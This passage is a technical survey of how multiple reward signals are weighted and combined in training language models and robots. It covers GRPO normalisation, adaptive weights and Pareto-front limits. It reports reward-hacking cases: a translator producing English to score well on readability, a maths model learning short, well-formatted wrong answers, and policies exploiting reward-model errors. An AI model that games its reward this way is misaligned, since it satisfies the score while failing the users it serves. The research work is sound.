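LoRe's 8.5-point lead on PRISM disappeared in the second study, but the set-ups differed. Bose's group worked from the frozen output of a larger model already trained to judge responses, while Lee's trained a small language model throughout. Each group also found its own method best, so an independent comparison would be more informative. For now, the gains on simulated users look much more secure than those on real people. In the second study, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues correctly predicted 81.1 per cent of new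 simulated users' choices, compared with 90.5 per cent for the pooled model.

VRF is designed for users who have answered very few questions. It converts each comparison into an estimate of what the user likes, with a measure of uncertainty, and combines the estimates, giving more influence to the more certain ones. It then compares the result with a typical profile for each shared sub-reward and uses softmax to turn closeness into weights. A new user's weights therefore draw on patterns in the whole population. In tests with one to nine comparisons per new PRISM user, VRF's lead over the best rival was largest with one comparison, at 1.9 percentage points.

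Although each user makes few comparisons, learning what users share takes much more data. Lee's group, for example, used 45 comparisons from each of 1,000 simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues needed several people to judge the same pairs, but the original PRISM data lacked such judgements, so they had language models simulate the users and supply them.

Learned sub-rewards also have no names. Shenfeld's group had GPT-4 label theirs by comparing high-scoring with low-scoring responses, which gave labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". These labels are guesses, and a sub-reward may measure something its label leaves out. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) adjusts the reward model's internal parameters for each user, combining a matrix shared by all users with a small personal one. This can capture more than reweighting can, but it leaves no short list of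 weights to read. If readability matters more, a designer can fit personal weights for written rubric items, which keep their plain meanings.

### Minimum, product and log-sigmoid

For a given prompt and user, all the forms above let a high score on one sub-reward make up for a low score on another at a constant rate. Someone who wants an answer to be both helpful and safe may not accept that. Nonlinear combinations can favour balance:

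| Reward profile | Equal-weight sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The sum is the same for both profiles, while the minimum and the product are both higher for the second. The minimum depends only on the worst score, so raising the 0.9 to 1 would leave it unchanged but would increase the product. Neither the minimum nor the product is the same as a hard constraint or a strict order of priority.

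Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a smoother alternative for sub-rewards learned with the Bradley–Terry model. They call a response good on one property if people would prefer it to a reference response. If $r_k$ is the response's reward and $r_k^{\text{ref}}$ the reference's, the probability that it is good is $\sigma(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the judgements on different properties are independent once the prompt and response are known, the probability that the response is good on all of them is the product of these terms. Its logarithm is

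$$u = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log \sigma\bigl(r_k - r_k^{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

Suppose one response has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The plain sum of rewards is 4.39 for both responses. But the chance of being good on both properties is 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second, so the new formula ranks the first higher.

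The formula also gives diminishing returns. Raising a response's chance of being good on a property from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds almost nothing. With plain rewards, the same change can make the response ten times as likely after training, although people would hardly notice the difference and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

The reference response is essential because comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't show whether that prompt's rewards are all too high or too low. This error cancels in a weighted sum, but it makes a nonlinear function bend in the wrong place. Results got worse when the researchers used the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt. For harmlessness, a polite refusal can serve as the reference. For helpfulness, they used sampled responses to estimate the score of a fairly good answer to each prompt.

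They then trained a small chatbot to be helpful and harmless, and compared their formula with the best of nine weighted sums. A response counted as a success if a separate, larger reward model scored it above the original chatbot's typical response on both properties. The chatbot trained with the new formula succeeded more often, however far training had moved it from its starting point. It also produced fewer responses that were strong on one property and weak on the other. This measure of success suits a method designed to satisfy both properties. Someone willing to give up a little harmlessness for much more help might rank the chatbots differently.

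The independence assumption matters when sub-rewards overlap. If two rubric items have the same criterion and a response has a 0.5 chance of meeting it, the formula uses 0.25 instead of 0.5. This double counting exaggerates a weakness on that criterion.

### Limiting each score

Another approach keeps the sum but changes each score before adding. This can help because scores with equal weights can still have unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for rubric items, where each score is the log-probability that the grader outputs "yes" minus the log-probability that it outputs "no". An item's influence is its weight times the average gap in score between responses that meet the item and those that don't. This gap averaged about 22 points but varied widely between items, with a standard deviation of about 9.

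Rescaling every item to make the gaps equal, the obvious remedy, made the rankings worse. The researchers measured this by counting how often the summed score put a whole group of responses in the right order, with responses that meet more criteria always ranked higher.

| Scores added together | Groups ranked entirely correctly |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 75.3% |
| Raw scores, rescaled to equal gaps | 70.3% |
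| Probabilities of meeting each item | 74.6% |
| Yes-or-no verdicts | 31.4% |

Part of the reason is that rescaling an item with a small gap magnifies its errors along with its signal. Yes-or-no verdicts did badly because they produce many ties. Fan and colleagues instead clip extreme scores, using limits estimated from the group of responses being compared. Clipping beat the other methods they tried, but the same response can get a different reward in a different group. The test also assumes that all criteria matter equally, so it doesn't show which method best matches people's preferences.

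### What nonlinearity costs

Some nonlinear combinations are as easy to fit as a weighted sum. If every score is positive, a designer can raise each one to the power of its weight and multiply the results. The logarithm of this product is

$$w_1 \log r_1 + w_2 \log r_2 + \dots + w_m \log r_m,$$

so logistic regression works once the designer has replaced each score with its logarithm. The same is true of any transformation chosen in advance. If the comparisons also have to determine the transformation, such as where a reference or clipping limit should be, the problem is generally no longer convex. It also needs more data, including comparisons between lopsided and balanced profiles. With a minimum, each comparison reveals something only about the lowest score on either side. And if the designer adds a term for every pair of the 89 rubric items that Gaebler and colleagues used, the fit has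 3,916 more weights to estimate.

Measuring speed from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 leaves a product's ranking unchanged, but it makes a minimum depend almost entirely on clearance. Adding a constant to every speed score doesn't change a weighted sum's ranking, but it can change the ranking by a product or a minimum. When a robot collects rewards at every step, it also matters whether the designer combines the scores at each step or after adding them up over the trip, which makes no difference for a weighted sum.

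The result is also harder to interpret, because the trade-off rate depends on the response. With the log-sigmoid formula, a small increase in sub-reward $k$ raises the combined reward at a rate of $1 - p_k$, where $p_k$ is the chance that the response is already good on that property. If both chances are 0.9, equal small gains in the two sub-rewards count the same. If they are 0.45 and 0.99, a small gain on the weaker property counts 55 times as much as an equal gain on the stronger one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found no clear meaning for weights in this formula and adjusted the balance through the references instead. Lowering the reference for helpfulness makes a response count as helpful enough at a lower helpfulness reward, so training concentrates more on harmlessness.

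A designer can test whether people's choices justify replacing the weighted sum with a nonlinear form. After fitting a weighted sum, she can ask people to choose between two options that it scores equally, one high on some rewards and low on others, and one balanced across them, and repeat this for many such pairs. If people choose the balanced option about half the time, a nonlinear form has little to add. If they choose it nearly every time, changing the weights is unlikely to fix the error across all such pairs.

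## Training a policy on the weighted sum

Once the weights are fixed, each behaviour gets a single number, and the training algorithm uses only that number. A sub-reward with four times the weight of another often has much less than four times the influence on what the policy learns, and sometimes it has none.

### What the algorithm does with the sum

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. The algorithm calculates the weighted sum $R_j$ for each response $j$, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$:

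$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar R}{s}.$$

The result is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Written out in sub-rewards, the advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{1}{s} \sum_{k} w_k \bigl(r_{k,j} - \bar r_k\bigr),$$

so a sub-reward matters only through its differences within the group. If every response gets the same score on it, its term is zero, whatever its weight.

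Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.8 and format 0.2, and the model writes four responses to a hard question. The table shows a group of four with no correct response and a group with one.

| Group | Responses | Weighted sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None correct | Two wrong, well formatted | 0.2 | 0.87 |
| None correct | Two wrong, badly formatted | 0 | −0.87 |
| One correct | One correct, well formatted | 1.0 | 1.47 |
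| One correct | One wrong, well formatted | 0.2 | −0.21 |
| One correct | Two wrong, badly formatted | 0 | −0.63 |

When no response is correct, only the format reward drives learning, and its low weight doesn't reduce the effect. Cutting the weight to 0.02 would make both the sums and their spread ten times smaller, which leaves the advantages unchanged. *Plan-R1* (2025), a study of trajectory planning, describes dividing by the spread $s$ as a hidden weight of $1/s$ on each group, and warns that it can distort training when the scale of the rewards encodes priorities. However, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that the division doesn't change the relative weights within a group, because all the responses share the same divisor.

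### How much influence a sub-reward has

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure influence by the correlation between a sub-reward and the advantage. For uncorrelated sub-rewards in a large group, this correlation is

$$\frac{w_k \sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2 \sigma_i^2}},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of sub-reward $k$ across responses to the same prompt. What counts is therefore the weight times the spread. If the model answers a question correctly one time in a hundred and formats half its responses well, correctness has a spread of about 0.1 and format 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correlations are 0.62 for correctness and 0.78 for format, so format has more influence despite its smaller weight.

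Groups are small in practice, which further reduces the influence of correctness. At that success rate, only 8 per cent of groups of eight contain a correct response, compared with 47 per cent of groups of 64. Sampling more responses, or choosing questions that the model sometimes gets right, therefore gives correctness more influence without changing the weights.

Ichihara's group found that training can go badly when one reward varies more than another. They trained small language models to translate English into easy Japanese, using one score for accuracy and one for readability in Japanese. The readability score varied more. In one example, a model trained with GRPO produced a simplified English sentence instead of Japanese, which scored 0.99 on readability and 0.57 on accuracy. Across the test set, this model's readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to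 0.60. A separate language model rated its translations above the untrained model's only 36 per cent of the time.

### Higher reward, fewer correct answers

Yuan and colleagues saw a similar failure in mathematics, where every sub-reward measured something useful. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 10,000 problems with eight responses per problem. The accuracy score was 1 for a correct final answer, and the format score was 1 if the response had a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length score was 1 up to 2,800 tokens (word fragments) and fell to zero at 3,000. All three scores had a weight of 1.

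Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, tidy, wrong answers, which score 2 out of 3. As these answers became more common, fewer groups contained a correct response for the model to learn from.

The weighted sum ranked a correct, tidy, short answer highest, with a score of 3. But it also ranked a wrong answer with good format and length above a correct one that failed on both, though few people would prefer the wrong answer. Part of the failure therefore comes from the equal weights. Fixing the weights at 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others raised accuracy after training from 37.5 to 45.9 per cent. Those weights only give the two kinds of answer the same score, and the study did not test fixed weights that favour accuracy more strongly.

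Yuan's group instead adjusts the weights during training. For each sub-reward, their method tracks a running average $\mu_k$, a spread $\sigma_k$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_k$. It then calculates

$$U_k = \operatorname{softplus}\bigl(5(\bar\mu - \mu_k)\bigr)\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}\right)\operatorname{softplus}(-5\Delta_k),$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the mean of the running averages and softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, is a smooth function that is always positive. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) The three factors are larger for a sub-reward that lags behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving. The weights are proportional to $U_k$ and average 1.

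Suppose three yes-or-no scores have not changed recently, and accuracy averages 0.2 while the other two average 0.95. Accuracy then gets a weight of 2.78 and the others get 0.11 each, so one unit of accuracy counts as much as 25 units of format.

The table gives average scores on three sets of competition problems.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
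| Qwen3-4B | None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | None | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Equal weights | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Adaptive weights | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 71.0 |

Training Qwen3-4B with equal weights made it worse at mathematics than no training at all. Adapting the weights fixed this, but lowered the format score by 24 points and the length score by 25. The researchers explain that hard problems need long reasoning, so responses reach the length limit before they are finished. The adaptive version is better overall only if people value a point of accuracy more than about 2.1 points of each of the other scores. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, adaptation lowered format and length by less than a point.

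A simpler rule, which gives more weight to whichever rewards have improved recently, reached 51.2 on accuracy with Qwen3-4B and kept format and length above 95. Someone who wants high scores on all three might well prefer that model. The same rule did badly on DeepSeek-Math-7B, with a mean score of 42.5.

Adaptive weights also helped on question answering with citations. The mean of correctness and citation quality rose from 51.0 to 59.1 for Qwen3-4B and from 59.2 to 75.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. For open-ended chat, with three of ArmoRM's heads as sub-rewards, the gains were about half a point. The scores from these heads rise and fall together, which leaves little imbalance to correct. The main results come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

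### Normalising each sub-reward separately

Another remedy is to put the sub-rewards on an equal footing before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a study from Nvidia, subtract each sub-reward's group average and divide by its own spread $s_k$. They then weight the results and add them:

$$A_j = \sum_k w_k \frac{r_{k,j} - \bar r_k}{s_k}.$$

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding sub-rewards doesn't make them larger.

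Suppose two responses are scored on two yes-or-no sub-rewards, and one response earns neither. GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response earns one sub-reward or both. Normalising each sub-reward separately gives −0.71 and 0.71 if it earns one, but −1.41 and 1.41 if it earns both.

Even with this method, the policy can't learn correctness from a group with no correct responses. But in such a group, the format reward keeps its weight of 0.2, which the shared divisor would have cancelled, so prompts on which correctness varies can have more influence on the batch.

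The drawback of normalising each sub-reward separately is that the trade-off rate changes from prompt to prompt, because each sub-reward has an effective weight of $w_k / s_k$, where $s_k$ is its standard deviation within the group of responses. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.6 and format 0.4. In a group of 16 responses, eight are correct and 15 are well formatted, and the one badly formatted response is correct. The weighted sum gives this response 0.6 and a wrong but well-formatted one 0.4. After separate normalisation, the effective weights are 1.16 for correctness and 1.60 for format, so the wrong response scores higher, only because nearly every response is well formatted and the standard deviation for format is therefore small.

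Liu and colleagues tested whether models call software tools correctly, averaging results over five runs. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. Its formatting was correct 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. Without the division by the spread, the model never learned the format.

The mathematics results show both a gain and a trade-off. The researchers rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives results on AIME, a hard school competition.

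| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

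GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, but accuracy remained below the untrained model's in all three cases.

Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. The researchers attribute the small effect to length being much easier to learn than correctness. Once nearly every response is short enough, the length score also hardly varies within a group, so changing its weight has little effect.

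Rewarding length only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, the 7B model reached 57.7 per cent on AIME, above its untrained score, and 12.3 per cent of its answers were too long. Lowering the weight on length also had a steadier effect. But adding the correctness condition changes the sub-reward, since a short wrong answer no longer earns anything for being short. Weights fitted to people's choices with the old length score would need refitting.

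Other researchers have had mixed results with separate normalisation. In Yuan and colleagues' test of GDPO with equal weights on Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 37.5 to 52.5 but the format score fell from 94.4 to 86.2. In coding tests by Hu and colleagues, GDPO's average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for three of four model sizes and 1.6 points higher for the largest. Hu and colleagues propose keeping one divisor for the whole group of responses, but calculating it from the correlations between sub-rewards so that those on a large scale don't dominate it. Their method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points, and it still ranks the responses in a group by their weighted sum.

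*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports that four versions of a similar method failed on a model that answers questions by searching. Verma argues that they failed because the five sub-rewards were correlated, so normalising them separately diluted the signal for correctness. A single reward that depended on correctness worked better. One version crashed and another ran out of memory, so the runs are weak evidence about the method itself.

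### Moving the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, offer one method for designers who know what people want and another for those who don't. If the weights are known, the method keeps them and multiplies the whole reward by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta H).$$

Here $\Delta H$ measures how much the latest version of the model extends the range of trade-offs that earlier versions had achieved. The factor is 0.5 if the range does not grow and approaches 2 if it grows a lot. It does not change the trade-off rates. But under GRPO as defined above, multiplying every reward in a group by the same factor does not change the advantages either, so it should have no effect unless the implementation differs. The reported GRPO results were indeed mixed. All three scores improved with weights that favoured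 accuracy, but accuracy fell slightly with equal weights.

If the weights are unknown, the method starts with equal ones and updates them by

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\, \nabla J_k \cdot \sum_i \nabla J_i\right),$$

then rescales them to add up to one. $J_k$ is the model's average score on sub-reward $k$, and its gradient $\nabla J_k$ is the change to the model's parameters that would raise that score fastest. The constants $\eta$ and $\mu$ control the speed of the updates. A sub-reward gains weight if there is still much to learn about it and if learning it also helps the others.

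Lu's group trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with sub-rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The scores below are averages over the best versions of the model from each run.

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed, equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| GRPO | Adaptive | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed, equal | 0.760 | 1,336 | 0.850 |
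| REINFORCE | Adaptive | 0.802 | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed, equal | 0.820 | 847 | 0.937 |
| RLOO | Adaptive | 0.820 | 701 | 0.980 |

The policy can also be trained with REINFORCE or RLOO. Runs with adaptive weights reached their best versions about six steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70, than runs with fixed equal weights. The adaptive weight on conciseness quickly fell from a third to about 0.2, yet the answers became shorter than in the fixed-weight runs. Reading the final weights as trade-off rates would therefore give the wrong idea of how concise the model was.

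Gains were limited for two other models, whose answers became less accurate as they got shorter. Adaptive weights seem to help most when the sub-rewards can improve together, but someone has to decide what to give up when they conflict.

*SAW* (2026) weights each sub-reward by a simpler signal, its spread relative to its average. The rationale is that a score that has almost stopped changing mostly adds noise.

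### When moved weights replace people's preferences

All these methods use the weights as a tool for learning, whereas weights fitted to comparisons represent how much of one reward people would give up for another. If training changes the fitted weights and ends with the changed values, the policy is optimized for trade-offs that nobody chose.

If the new policy is better on every sub-reward, its weighted sum is higher under any positive weights. Lu's adaptive GRPO model, for example, was more accurate, briefer and clearer than the one trained with equal weights. Yuan's adaptive Qwen3-4B was more accurate but worse on format and length, so whether the change was worthwhile depends on how people weight the three.

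Yuan's group lets designers multiply the adaptive weights by fixed preferences. The group tested this with preferences of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other rewards, which doubles the relative value of accuracy. With fixed weights, the same change had raised accuracy by more than eight points. With adaptive weights, accuracy was 60.2, compared with 60.7 without any stated preference, and format and length barely changed either. The adaptation seems to have overridden the preference.

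*MetaRubric* (2026) tries to prevent this. It sorts rubric items into four levels of importance, each with a base weight, and raises the weights of the kinds of items that the current policy often fails. It constrains these adjustments on the principle that "Reweighting should change emphasis, not what the rubric values."

A designer could also use adaptive weights early on, when some sub-rewards hardly vary, and return to the fitted weights before training ends. By then the policy should produce enough correct responses for correctness to affect training. Neither Yuan's group nor Lu's tried this. At the least, the designer can save several versions of the policy and choose the one with the highest fitted weighted sum.

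### Steering along the Pareto front

Liu and colleagues fit weights on the simplex for robot arms. Each time they refit the weights, the policy has to move from the optimum for the old weights to the optimum for the new ones. They argue that ordinary training may pass through policies that are worse than necessary on several sub-rewards at once.

The policies that are Pareto-optimal form the Pareto front. To keep the policy near it, the method combines two directions:

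$$g_{\text{total}} = \nabla_\theta J_\pi(\theta) - \lambda\,\text{ParetoExplore}(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $J_\pi$ for the usual training loss under the new weights. ParetoExplore is a direction along the front from the current policy, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Training moves the parameters against $g_{\text{total}}$, which lowers the loss and pushes the policy along the front.

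The abstract calls this a "safe" path that avoids doing worse on any sub-reward. That can't be right for a policy already on the Pareto front, where improving on one sub-reward means doing worse on another. At best, the path avoids doing worse on one sub-reward without improving on another.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks (unlocking a door, opening a window, opening a cabinet door and picking up household objects), with five random seeds each. They compared it with a reward designed by experts and with two other methods: Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward, and Self-Alignment, in which a language model also supplies the preferences. On the door and window tasks, the method learned faster than Text2Reward, and its final performance was close to that of the experts' reward. On the other two tasks, it improved more smoothly than Self-Alignment,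 and it beat the experts' reward on the cabinet task.

The published evidence is two pages with four graphs of success rates. The text does not state who or what supplied the comparisons, or how many there were. It states only that the weights were fitted with "standard" preference-based techniques, and does not give their values. No test leaves out the Pareto term or keeps the weights equal, so the good results could come mainly from the sub-rewards that the language model wrote. Success rate is also a poor test of preferences, because it measures whether the door opened but not whether the robot balanced speed, smoothness and energy as people wanted.

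### Why weights fitted early can fail later

If the weights are fitted before training, people have to judge the behaviour of an untrained or half-trained policy. A weighted sum usually only approximates people's preferences, so the weights that fit best depend on which behaviour people compared. If the sum described their preferences exactly, enough varied comparisons would give weights that work everywhere.

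Suppose residents value each unit of the delivery robot's speed at 1 and each unit of clearance at 2 up to a score of 0.5, but at only 0.2 beyond that, because the robot is then far enough away. An early policy passes close to everybody, so all the comparisons involve clearance below 0.5 and the fitted clearance weight is 2. Training with this weight produces a robot that stays farther from people. If it gives up 0.3 of speed to raise clearance from 0.6 to 0.9, the weighted sum rises by 0.3, but the value to residents falls by 0.24.

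*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general argument that a reward fitted to the first policy's behaviour is the best approximation only for that behaviour. The fit gets worse as training changes the policy, and even unlimited comparisons of the first policy's behaviour would not correct it.

Training can also produce behaviour that didn't appear in any of the early comparisons. For example, people who compared the untrained model's Japanese translations would have had no reason to consider a translation that wasn't in Japanese.

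Refitting the weights in a loop addresses this by asking people about the policy's current behavior. The main drawback is the time people spend on new comparisons.

If the designer discards the old answers, the robot's clearance weight falls to 0.2, because all the new comparisons involve clearance above 0.5. The next policy will then give up 0.4 of clearance for 0.1 of speed and pass close to pedestrians again. If she keeps all the answers, the weight settles somewhere between 0.2 and 2, which is wrong for clearance both below and above 0.5. Both choices fail because a single weight can't describe how the value of clearance levels off. Replacing clearance with a score that stops rising at 0.5 would nearly solve the problem.

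Sometimes the weighted sum needs a new sub-reward during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of responses as training proceeds to find criteria that the original rubric missed. This improved results by up to eight percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone.

More rounds are not always better. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating a policy and updating a neural network that supplies its reward. Both improved, but according to the paper, the policy may start to exploit the reward's errors if the rounds continue without limit. To decide whether to run another round, a designer can have people judge a random sample of pairs from the current policy. If the existing weights predict these judgments as well as they predicted the earlier ones, there is little reason to refit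 them.

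## Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot express

A weighted sum with fixed weights trades one reward against another at the same rate in every situation. If speed and clearance have equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in speed makes up for a loss of 0.1 in clearance, whether the delivery robot is crossing an empty square or brushing against someone. People's comparisons can show which single rate fits best, but collecting more of them cannot make the rate vary.

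### When a constant rate is wrong

Extra clearance may stop mattering once the robot is far enough away. A resident may have a minimum clearance below which no gain in speed is acceptable. A company may give clearance strict priority, so that speed decides only between routes with equal clearance. The value of one thing can also depend on another, as when residents mind noise only if the robot passes close to them.

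Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives a condition, called mutual preferential independence, for when considerations can be scored separately and summed. For three or more considerations, it requires that a person's trade-offs among any of them don't depend on the levels of the rest. Suppose a resident chooses between a fast, noisy robot and a slow, quiet one. She picks the fast one if both keep well away from her and the quiet one if both pass close. Her trade-off between speed and noise depends on distance, so no sum of separate scores for speed, noise and distance can describe her choices.

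If the condition holds, along with some technical ones, a sum of the form

$$v_1(r_1) + v_2(r_2) + \dots + v_m(r_m)$$

describes the person's preferences, but each $v_k$ can be a curve. A weighted sum also needs every $v_k$ to be a straight line. Diminishing returns are therefore easy to handle by transforming the score in advance, as with the clearance score that stops rising at 0.5. The resident who minds noise only at close range needs a new sub-reward that scores exactly that.

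Large weights can imitate a strict priority if the scores come in steps. If clearance moves in steps of 0.1 and speed runs from 0 to 1, no gain in speed can outweigh the loss of one step of clearance when the clearance weight is more than ten times the speed weight. No finite ratio is enough if clearance can take any value. Even at 100 to 1, a gain of 0.2 in speed outweighs a loss of 0.001 in clearance.

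*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses a partial version of this for language models that search for information. The reward is the answer's score, from 0 to 1, plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right documents. The bonus is at most 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. But search progress can outweigh a smaller difference between answers. An answer that scores 0.5 after a perfect search gets 0.75, while an answer that scores 0.7 after a useless search gets only 0.7.

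### A route that no weights select

Suppose the delivery robot has three routes to choose from.

| Route | Speed | Clearance | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Wide | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three routes are Pareto-optimal, because each beats either of the others on one score and loses on the other. If the weights add up to one, the middle route has a weighted sum of 0.4. The fast route's sum equals the speed weight and the wide route's equals the clearance weight, and the larger of these is at least 0.5. One of the extreme routes therefore has a higher sum than the middle one for every choice of weights.

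On a graph of speed against clearance, the middle route lies below the straight line joining the other two. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes such options as lying in concave regions of the Pareto front, where no linear weighting ranks them first.

A resident who insists on at least 0.3 on both scores accepts only the middle route. If she compares it with each of the other two, her difference vectors are (−0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.6). They add up to (−0.2, −0.2), so no positive weights can agree with both answers. If the fit allows negative weights, both weights diverge to minus infinity, and the robot learns to be slow and to crowd people. If the fit requires weights of at least zero, both are zero, and the model predicts a 50% chance of either answer, although she followed a simple rule both times. Ranking the routes by the minimum or the product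 of their two scores would have picked the middle route.

### Randomising between routes

A defender of the weighted sum can reply that the robot doesn't need the middle route. If it tosses a coin before each trip and takes the fast route on heads and the wide route on tails, it averages 0.5 on both scores. Both averages are higher than the middle route's scores, so if the robot can randomise, the middle route is no longer Pareto-optimal in terms of average scores.

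The reply also applies to any decision process with finitely many situations and actions. In such a process, every policy has a list of how often it takes each action in each situation. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) builds on the fact that these lists form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two lists is also the list of some policy. A policy's average score on a sub-reward is a weighted total of the entries in its list, so the average reward profiles that policies can reach also form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal average profile therefore maximises the weighted sum for some weights.

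However, it may not be the only maximum. With equal weights, the fast route, the wide route and every mixture of them score 0.5, and an ordinary training algorithm could return any of them. Language-model training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and this penalty breaks such ties. Jiang's group shows that with this penalty, and under some technical assumptions, each list of weights has exactly one best policy and every Pareto-optimal average is best for some weights.

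Suppose the robot's original policy takes each route a third of the time and the penalty has a strength of 0.1. With equal weights, the best policy takes the fast and wide routes 42 per cent of the time each and the middle route 16 per cent, for an average of 0.48 on both scores. Raising the speed weight from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the average speed score from 0.48 to 0.83, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 lifts the score only from 0.996 to 0.998. Evenly spaced weights therefore produce policies that are bunched together, and a designer who tries ten such weights may see little of the range between the extremes. SURF, a method proposed by Jiang and colleagues, estimates how fast the averages change with the weights and spaces the weights to compensate.

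Randomising works well when people care about averages. A company that pays for electricity by the month has no reason to mind if one trip uses a lot and the next uses little. Randomising fails when every run has to meet the floor. A pedestrian meets the robot on one particular trip, and under the coin toss every trip scores zero on either speed or clearance, so the resident would reject all of them. Similarly, a chatbot that alternates between useless and dangerous answers may have acceptable average helpfulness and safety without ever giving an acceptable answer.

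### Is a single reward enough?

Researchers have argued about a broader version of this question. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence. By reward they mean a single number, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases.

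Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a special case of a list of rewards, one with just one entry. They accept that one reward may be enough for abilities such as imitation, but argue that a weighted sum misses options in concave regions and that no single number can represent a strict priority order. They also argue that a system that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when people's priorities change and explain which trade-off led to a bad decision, both of which are hard for a system that has seen only the total.

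Part of the disagreement comes from treating "single number" and "weighted sum" as the same thing. A reward of 1 when both of a trip's scores are above 0.3, and 0 otherwise, is a single number, and it selects the middle route. The three routes are therefore a counterexample to a weighted sum of speed and clearance, but not to the use of one reward. The designer could also keep the sum and add this threshold reward as a third sub-reward. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the middle route gets 0.52 and the others get 0.4. Someone still has to think of the threshold and set it at 0.3, because fitting weights to the original two scores will never produce it.

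*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists five conditions that determine exactly which preferences a single reward can represent. One of them, independence, requires that a person who prefers one option to another still prefers it when both are mixed with the same chance of a third option.

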